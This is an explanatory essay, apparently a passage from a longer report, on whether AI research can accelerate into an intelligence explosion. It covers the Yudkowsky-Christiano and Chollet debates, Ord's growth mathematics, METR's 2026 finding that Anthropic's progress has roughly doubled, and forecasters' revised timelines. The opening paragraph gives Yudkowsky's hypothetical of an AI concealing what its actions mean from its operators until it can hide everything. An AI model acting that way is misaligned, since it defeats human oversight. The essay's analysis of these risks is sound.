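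In 2021 Yudkowsky answered the essay almost passage by passage. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our brain machinery and less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world. He added that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also imagined a case in which a small difference in ability would completely change an AI's behaviour. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what its actions meant from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught, whereas one that could hide everything might act at once.

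Christiano had already offered an explanation for the sudden jump from apes to humans. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or engineering, and traits not under selection can change abruptly. AI companies try to make their systems more useful at every step, so usefulness should improve more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that evolution nevertheless produced a fairly small change to an ape's brain that made it far better at a huge range of things, so AI developers could come across something similar.

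Both points seem right. The human case is good evidence that such a jump is possible, but it is one case, and the process that produced it was not aimed at what we now value in humans. We can infer little from it about how often developers who do aim for those qualities would find a jump instead of a series of steps.

Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement has a threshold like the one he had already illustrated with a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after ten thousand generations, but if each leads to 1.001 more, they grow to about 22 billion. He therefore expected great self-improvement to follow mediocre self-improvement within perhaps a month, or an hour.

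The reactor is a poor guide to AI research near the threshold, because research below the threshold slows down but doesn't die out. In the simple workforce model, with plenty of chips for experiments, no duplicated effort and a first doubling of six months, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about 64 months if r is 0.98, just below the threshold. If r is 1.02, just above it, the same gain takes about 56 months. The two cases would look much the same for several years, though they would differ enormously in the long run. A sudden jump would need something that raised r a lot at once, as Yudkowsky thinks happened to our ancestors.

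Experience with large models favours Christiano on this point. GPT-4 made modest improvements to its own scaffold in 2023, and about three years later the research loop still looked too weak to sustain itself. The mediocre stage has therefore lasted much longer than a month. Results on particular tasks have also tended to pass through intermediate values, even when they rose quickly, as in Anthropic's test of speeding up training code.

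The economic half of his prediction remains untested. World output is growing at an ordinary rate, which fits both views. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to limit the economic effects of weaker systems, so that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". A four-year doubling of output would count heavily against Yudkowsky, and an explosion without one would count just as heavily against Christiano.

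Someone who expects a jump can also argue that large language models are the wrong kind of AI to judge by. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a far more powerful kind, which needs much less computing, will emerge suddenly, before the world is prepared for it. The obvious objection is that somebody would have found it by now, given the money at stake. The author concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive as sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier, but cites wheels on suitcases as an exception. This view is coherent, and smooth progress in language models can't refute it, but it depends on an invention that nobody has described in enough detail to say when it would come or how well it would work.

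### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The third kind of suddenness comes from the mathematics. In the basic growth equation, the speed of improvement depends on ability, A, raised to some power. If the power is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and A reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord shows that the infinity follows from the use of powers, which economists choose largely for convenience. With other equations, growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

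His example is the equation dA/dt = A log A. The proportional growth rate is log A, which rises with A, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A rises so slowly that A stays finite at every date. The table compares this equation with dA/dt = A^1.1, with A starting at 2 and time measured in years.

| Years | A log A | A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 168 | 22 |
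| 3 | 1.1 million | 97 |
| 4 | 27 quadrillion | 540 |
| 9.3 | Finite | Infinite |

After four years, the curve that never reaches infinity is about fifty trillion times as high as the one that eventually does. Whether the equation has a singularity is therefore a bad guide to how fast AI would improve in the years that matter to us.

Growth of this kind could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slightly as A grew, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord notes that Kurzweil had preferred the same equation for a similar reason, and that Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Kurzweil, the man most closely associated with the singularity, therefore doubted that there would be one in the mathematical sense.

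Ord considers that equation little more than a curiosity by itself, since growth could easily leave the narrow range it describes if ideas got harder to find. His more important objection is that all such curves treat improvement as continuous. An AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one, so progress comes in steps, each lasting one generation time.

Suppose two AI self-improvement loops both start at 1 unit of ability. The first multiplies ability by ten every three months. The second adds only 1 unit per turn, but its first turn takes 12 months and each later turn takes half as long as the one before.

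| Months | Tenfold gain every three months | One unit per turn, each turn half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 18 | 1 million | 3 |
| 21 | 10 million | 4 |
| 22.5 | 10 million | 5 |
| 24 | 100 million | Infinite |

The first loop doesn't reach infinity by any finite date, because only a finite number of three-month turns fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. This holds even if the gains rise from tenfold to a hundredfold to a thousandfold. The second loop does reach infinity, because infinitely many turns fit into 24 months. About an hour before the end, it has completed only fourteen turns and its ability is 15.

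Ord proves that a loop of this kind can reach infinity only if the lengths of all its turns add up to a finite time and the gains from all its turns add up to an infinite amount. The total time can be infinite even if the turns keep getting shorter. For example, if they take 12 months divided by one, two, three and so on, they shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length has no limit.

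If AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, the usual models would suggest that it was heading for infinity, but ability that kept growing in this pattern would always remain finite. Ord adds that measurements over any limited period cannot settle whether growth will reach infinity, because it might behave differently later. If Cunningham and colleagues measured a research loop as strong enough to sustain itself, that would be evidence of a coming explosion but not proof.

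Some measures of ability could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate only rises to 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's measure of task length behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite value would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR uses, but it might still be worse than a person at learning new skills.

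### How long one turn takes

In an actual AI company, the generation time depends on which part of the system the researchers are changing.

- A new scaffold can take seconds to write.
- An experiment on a small model can take half an hour, but one close to the size of the newest models may take weeks.
- The training run for a leading model took about three months in early 2025, and companies then left one to two years between major models.
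- Testing takes as long as the tasks in the test, so a company that wants to know whether a new model can manage a week-long project has to let it try.
- New chips take longer still. Ord reckons in decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips.

The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops keep producing improvements too. This fits the experiments on scaffolds, where the underlying model stayed the same and there was no runaway improvement.

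Training looks like the most serious delay in the software loop, because a company may have to train each new generation from scratch. Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates very roughly that without retraining, efficiency would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the company would also have to halve the length of its training runs. One more doubling of efficiency would allow this, because the company could train an equally good model with half the computing, which takes half the time if the work divides neatly among the chips. The pace of progress would then double after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration would take about 20 per cent longer.

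Davidson also built a simple simulation in which AI takes over all the research while training runs are still long. Efficiency doubles roughly every month at first, and the explosion ends when efficiency becomes infinite in the model. The table gives the length of the explosion in months.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
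|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining doubles or triples the time. The first estimate added only 20 per cent because it assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. In the simulation, full automation arrives before they have done so. A jump at the start would therefore slow the rise that followed.

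Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training still takes about three months when it begins. Big gains from changes that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a finished model, could make it quicker. Forethought presents this as a rough research note, and Ord's later work shows a weakness in the simulation, which treats retraining as continuous and so lets the loop speed up without limit. A real company could halve a 90-day training run seven times, to about seventeen hours, but each halving would use up a doubling of efficiency, and at some point the run could get no shorter.

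A minimum generation time rules out an infinite curve but still allows a very fast rise. Suppose each turn doubles ability and the first four turns take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, after which every turn takes the minimum of one month. At 24 months, when the curve without a minimum reaches infinity, ability is 32 times its starting level. Ten months later it is more than 32,000 times that level. Ord thinks a rise of roughly this shape is plausible. Growth would speed up while the turns get shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't, and level off as the room for improvement runs out.

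There are few direct estimates of how long the whole rise would take. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to being able to do all of them. Assuming that AI reaches that point by 2100, he put the chance of this taking less than three months at about 10 per cent, less than a year at 25 per cent, less than three years at 50 per cent and less than ten years at 80 per cent. He expected significantly superhuman systems within about a year of AI being able to do all the tasks. These are one researcher's judgements, and he also wrote the note on retraining, so the two are not independent evidence.

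A short rise without a jump is the best supported of the three kinds of suddenness, provided the loop proves strong enough to run. A reasonable guess is that it would last months to a few years. A rise over days would require either much larger gains from improvements that don't need retraining than we have seen so far, or the kind of invention that *Foom & Doom 1* predicts. A jump is still possible, but the best precedent for it is the evolution of apes, and AI systems have already spent three years being mediocre at improving AI, which counts against a jump. Real growth will not reach infinity in any useful sense, but it could have large practical effects without doing so. As Ord points out, if AI made research ten times faster and then stopped speeding it up, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

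## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Anthropic is probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025, and its own AI systems are probably the main reason. Both judgements come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw far more of the company's internal data than outsiders usually do, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication. Readers therefore have to take METR's conclusions partly on trust.

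### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It held about fifteen interviews and examined records of test scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

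The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs finished between July and October 2026.

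In the twelve months since October 2025, the scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the test tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the published benchmark evidence is weaker than it appears from the 1.9 estimate alone.

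Overall, METR estimates that the pace is about twice what it was, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests partly on evidence that METR could not publish, and most but not all of the team agreed with it.

METR lists several ways it could be wrong. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. The index also covers tasks with checkable answers, and provides little evidence about the open-ended research that agents did badly in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. On the other hand, the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects, and some growth rates seem to have increased again recently.

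METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. It sent Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it.

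METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It added that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. None of this suggests that METR distorted its findings, and it said where its conclusions depended on hidden evidence. But nobody outside METR and Anthropic can repeat the analysis.

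### How much of the extra speed comes from AI

A company can speed up for many reasons, so METR also had to estimate how much of the speedup came from AI. It is confident that faster growth in computing power used for training was not the cause, because Anthropic used more each year but the growth did not accelerate.

METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. The same calculation gives 1.8 for METR's rounder figure of 2, and about 1.2 and 2.6 for the outer figures of 1.3 and 3.

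The 80 per cent is the least certain figure in the assessment. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises the argument for AI as the main cause today, which is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it has lasted so long.

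That argument is reasonable, but one new method can supply improvements for years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that method and kept extending it. From Anthropic's scores alone, an outsider could not tell another such advance from the effects of AI labour, and the evidence that might distinguish them is mostly in the redacted pages.

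According to Brinsa, one researcher said in an interview that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, and that with AI they now try far more. Staff said that AI mainly assisted people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". This is recursive self-improvement in the partial sense, with human researchers still involved.

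METR found no convincing evidence that algorithms, data or computing would hold Anthropic back within the next twelve months. It is not very confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

### Why the released models look ordinary

Many people who follow AI closely had seen no such doubling. On Epoch's own index, which covers publicly known models from many companies, the best score has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024.

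Delay is part of the explanation. Suppose the score of a company's best internal model rises by one point a month until October 2025 and two points a month afterwards, and the company releases each model six months after its staff start using it. In the year to October 2026, the best internal score rises 24 points, but the best released model's score rises only 18, because half of that year's releases date from the slower period. Outsiders would see progress at 1.5 times the old pace and might attribute the difference to noise.

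Estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic have risen. The company's document on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it added the newest unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models make that harder to believe because they continue the steeper trend.

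When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make the 1.9 figure too high, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the lower figure among the report's main limitations but still considers the central finding significant.

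A third possible reason is that Anthropic and Epoch calculate their indexes differently. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in just over two. A reader replied that both estimates used the same Anthropic data. If so, people drew opposite conclusions from the same scores, which can easily happen when a trend depends on a single new model.

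### Why people's own estimates mislead

Anthropic's staff report a far bigger change than the benchmarks show. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

A 2025 experiment by METR showed how badly people can judge whether AI speeds up their work. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

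Those programmers were using early-2025 models on code they already knew extremely well, so their slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Their misjudgment is more likely than the slowdown to recur with newer models, since even after weeks of working with the tools, they believed the tools had sped them up.

Even when people accurately judge how much faster they work with AI, the speedup can overstate the gain in the value of their work. In a METR (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People who can do a task quickly often do more of it, including versions that were not worth doing before.

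A speedup in one part of a job also overstates the gain for the whole job. A researcher who spends 40 per cent of her time writing code, and does it ten times as fast with AI, is only a little over one and a half times as productive overall, though the gain would feel much larger while she was coding.

Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment but has other problems. Anthropic called its eightfold rise in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) inferred a more than twofold productivity gain from that rise, assuming that a line of AI-written code is as good and as concise as a line from earlier years. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

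"Productivity" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a demanding but clear definition of a fourfold gain, under which the company would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

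Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that a gain of this size may now be real. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she works backwards from the doubled pace to the gain in labour it would need. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the old pace and only progress in algorithms sped up, that progress would have to be three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms had supplied two thirds, it would have to be two and a half times as fast.

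Finding better algorithms also takes researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the growth in chips is unchanged, a threefold speed-up requires nine times the labour, because the labour needed is the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten times, because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner.

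Her estimate of ten is close to the twelve in the Slack polls, but it depends heavily on the assumptions, and she says that substantially more or less is plausible. If AI raised the pace only 1.7 times, the same reasoning gives about four to six times the labour before allowing for harder ideas. The calculation does show that merely doubling productivity is unlikely to double the pace, so if Anthropic's researchers were only twice as productive, something other than AI labour probably caused much of the speed-up.

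### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

Anthropic had been publishing its own assessments for months before METR published its assessment, and METR had criticised them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but replied that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR found too small and too coarse, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its own view on tests of the model and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR reported that kind of acceleration at Anthropic.

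Anthropic conceded more in its Risk Report of August 2026. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and had become less sure of this because its best tests were saturating. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company wrote there that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is a strange way to describe an estimate this close to two to the public.

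The factor of two matters because Anthropic has attached a commitment to it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automated research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

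In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling due to AI. In early November it wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

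Both positions are defensible. A factor of 1.7 falls short if AI by itself has to supply the whole doubling, but a total of about two may be enough if AI only has to be the plausible main cause. Comparing with the *fastest* earlier rate is also stricter than comparing with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, as METR does. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would report further on where it stands.

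Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in their judgement would affect the whole series. The index also measures who leads the work rather than how quickly results arrive. If the work Claude leads were mostly routine, handing it over might barely change the company's pace. Still, such a steep rise in six months would be surprising unless the models were getting much better at managing projects.

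Anthropic says Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware, which reported the figure, notes that nobody outside the company had audited its numbers.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. But a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Naam found that OpenAI's results on real tasks from its own research were roughly flat over successive models. That fits poorly with a feedback loop that is strengthening quickly, although a fixed set of tasks may miss improvements in work that the company did not previously attempt.

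In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. Under the rules it published in 2025, High meant that a model helps about as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, Critical, was for models that could fully automate AI research or make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI uses these ratings to decide when to add safeguards. A High rating means that the company has a useful research assistant, which few people would now dispute, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research is going.

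OpenAI has also published something closer to a direct measurement. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company released a record of how its models' perplexity after pretraining had improved over time, and asked its rivals to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A public record would let outsiders look for changes in the pace of pretraining progress, but it would miss gains from reinforcement learning and couldn't show whether people or AI found the improvements.

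### A higher speed or a rising one

An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep speeding up. A company that doubles its pace once and then stays there has made an important gain, but its feedback loop may not be getting stronger. METR's headline figure is an average over a year, so it could reflect a single jump, continued acceleration or some other pattern.

The table shows three imaginary companies, each of which makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in 24 months at its old pace. The first gets a single large boost and then returns to its old pace. The second switches to double its old pace. The third speeds up steadily from its old pace to three times that pace.

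| Period | One boost, then the old speed | Double speed throughout | Speed that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 15 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Second quarter | 3 | 6 | 5.25 |
| Third quarter | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Fourth quarter | 3 | 6 | 8.25 |
| Whole year | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Following year, if the pattern continues | 12 | 24 | 48 |

METR's data provide some evidence about the first column. If Anthropic had made one leap and then slowed, its later models would have fallen back towards the earlier trend line. The three unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely.

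The other two columns are much harder to tell apart. By the last quarter they differ by only about two months of progress, and the evidence consists of a few models whose scores are uncertain. The estimate for the whole year ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, which is too wide to show whether autumn was faster than spring. METR sees no bottleneck ahead and so warns of a significant risk of further acceleration, but that is a judgement about the future.

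One argument that the loop is strengthening needs less precise data. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025 and AI matters more now, so AI's contribution has probably grown even if the overall pace has been steady. Cotra adds that, as ideas get harder to find, maintaining a doubled pace takes more and more labour. Since Anthropic can't hire people that quickly, the help from AI would have to keep increasing. This argument is persuasive if AI is the main cause of the speedup, which again depends on the 80 per cent figure.

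A rising pace of progress would not prove that AI self-improvement sustains itself, because Anthropic was adding chips and staff all year. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but it could not observe what would have happened if training compute had not grown at all.

Davidson, whose models of the loop supplied many of the estimates in this debate, separates the two conclusions in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He made a strong update towards full automation of AI research arriving soon, but only a moderate one towards an explosion afterwards. He splits the loop into three stages:

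- **More capable models supply more research labour.** He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did, because a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour. The 15 per cent threshold of Cunningham and colleagues concerns this stage and the next one together.
- **More labour produces more research in total.** Here he moved only a little. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of chips stops progress almost at once, but the shortage could still bite later. Some algorithms may also help only when training runs keep growing.
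- **More research produces more capable models.** This stage looks somewhat stronger too, because part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning being unusually fruitful, rather than from extra effort.

Davidson also notes that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to conclude that research was paying off better than expected, which strengthens the case for the third stage instead of the first. A sceptic can avoid both conclusions only by doubting the speed-up itself, which is still possible because an alternative estimate is as low as 1.1.

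### Forecasters change their dates

METR's result startled several forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The largest published revision came five days after the assessment, from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The group forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, roughly meaning AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect it in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows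 development by much. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates in several ways.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
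| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of their earlier model that match a speed-up of 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share most of their evidence. They rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's internal figures, including the self-reports that METR considered very weak. If AI's true speed-up were 1.2 times, most of these dates would probably be later.

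The last row has a more specific problem. Before the assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026 less than a 4 per cent chance. The model may have been wrong, or the new estimate may be. If, for illustration, METR was five times more likely to report a figure this high if it was true than if it was false, someone who had believed the 4 per cent should raise it to about 17 per cent. Accepting METR's figure outright requires either much stronger evidence or less trust in the old model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model and reached no strong conclusion.

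They do show how much the model's forecasts depend on the recent path of the speed-up due to AI. When they also require that speed-up to have been 1.2 times in May, the forecasts come later, because many of the runs that match only November were accelerating even more steeply.

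## Whether faster AI research would produce superintelligence

A company that doubles the pace of its AI research, as METR thinks Anthropic has, gets its next models sooner. Good made a much stronger claim, that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. For that to happen, the extra research has to produce systems that can do what no person or team can, and most of the recent models of the loop leave this step out.

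### More researchers or better ones

Those models describe what Ord calls a labour explosion. If algorithmic efficiency rises a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each is no better than before.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing speed, from an intelligence explosion. Suppose a society of simulated human minds runs on a computer that becomes 100 times as fast. People outside would see it produce a century of work in a year. The simulated minds would notice no change, because everything around them would have sped up equally, and they would be no more intelligent than before.

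Ord nevertheless treats the labour models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors smarter. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the best plan presumably mixes both kinds of work. A company can ignore an option that doesn't help, so having it shouldn't slow progress. The Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to think that making successors smarter is valuable. Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their peers.

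This lower bound on the amount of research holds as long as the labour model is right, but it falls if thousands of copies add less than the model assumes. It is much weaker as a claim about intelligence, because the option to make smarter systems might turn out to bring little benefit.

But a company can also use more efficient training methods to get a more capable model from the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each doubling in efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points. If that relationship continued, a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, would add about 45 points, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

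Ord thinks that even with unlimited computing power, today's designs and training methods might level off in fields where no program can rate the results. Efficiency could then become infinite in the model without producing a system that outperforms people in every field.

### Abilities that the loop doesn't need

Cunningham and colleagues model this doubt by separating narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter in the wider economy. The software loop requires only the narrow ones. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in efficiency and whether that gain shrinks.

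For example, suppose that each doubling of efficiency takes three quarters as long as the last, and that AI's skill at speeding up training code doubles each time. Suppose also that its skill at planning clinical trials, which no program can score, rises by 20 per cent with the first doubling, 10 per cent with the second, 5 per cent with the third and so on.

| Months | Skill at speeding up training code | Skill at planning clinical trials |
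|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 21 | 4 | 1.32 |
| 28 | 8 | 1.39 |
| 33 | 16 | 1.42 |
| 48 | Infinite | 1.46 |

Cunningham and colleagues find such a split plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, though they call their clean division a strong simplification. The fast-improving group could include much of mathematics and programming, and progress there might eventually extend to work that is harder to check. They argue that the link between efficiency and capability has been roughly constant so far. But they measure capability with the ECI, an index built from benchmarks, which could easily miss a widening gap in work that nobody can score.

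AI research needs some abilities that are hard to score. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed mainly because they misjudged their own tests, and that kind of judgement is useful in almost any field. If AI research requires it, a loop that kept accelerating would be evidence that AI systems had acquired it. Otherwise, the loop could run for a long time and leave systems with poor judgement. A defender therefore can't assume both that AI research is easy to automate because a program can score the results, and that automating it would produce superior judgement in every other field.

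### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, attacked the last step more directly in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. He wrote that a human brain specialises in the problem of being human, as an octopus's brain specialises in being an octopus. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

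Yudkowsky replied, convincingly, that most of those possible problems have no pattern at all, whereas our world is full of patterns. He illustrated generality with two ways of predicting coin flips. One predictor always puts the chance of heads at 73 per cent. The other uses a rule from probability theory that, after *M* heads and *N* tails, puts it at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). If a coin has landed heads 73 times in 100, the rule gives 72.5 per cent, almost as good as the fixed predictor's estimate. If another coin has landed heads 7 times in 100, the rule gives about 8 per cent, while the fixed predictor still gives 73. The rule is usefully more general, and a person, who can also spot a repeating sequence, is more general still.

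Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and an environment. Children who grow up in the wild do not develop ordinary human abilities, so he thought that improving a brain could not by itself make a mind arbitrarily intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that children always had human company, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could manage without it. He added that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go far better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

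This exchange is more evenly balanced. Yudkowsky is right that Chollet gave no reason to think the necessary experience must take decades. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play and score millions of games, whereas a biologist may have to wait months for cells to grow. Language models are now some evidence for each side. Much of their ability comes from human culture, as Chollet would expect, but they learned it from stored text, without a childhood or a body.

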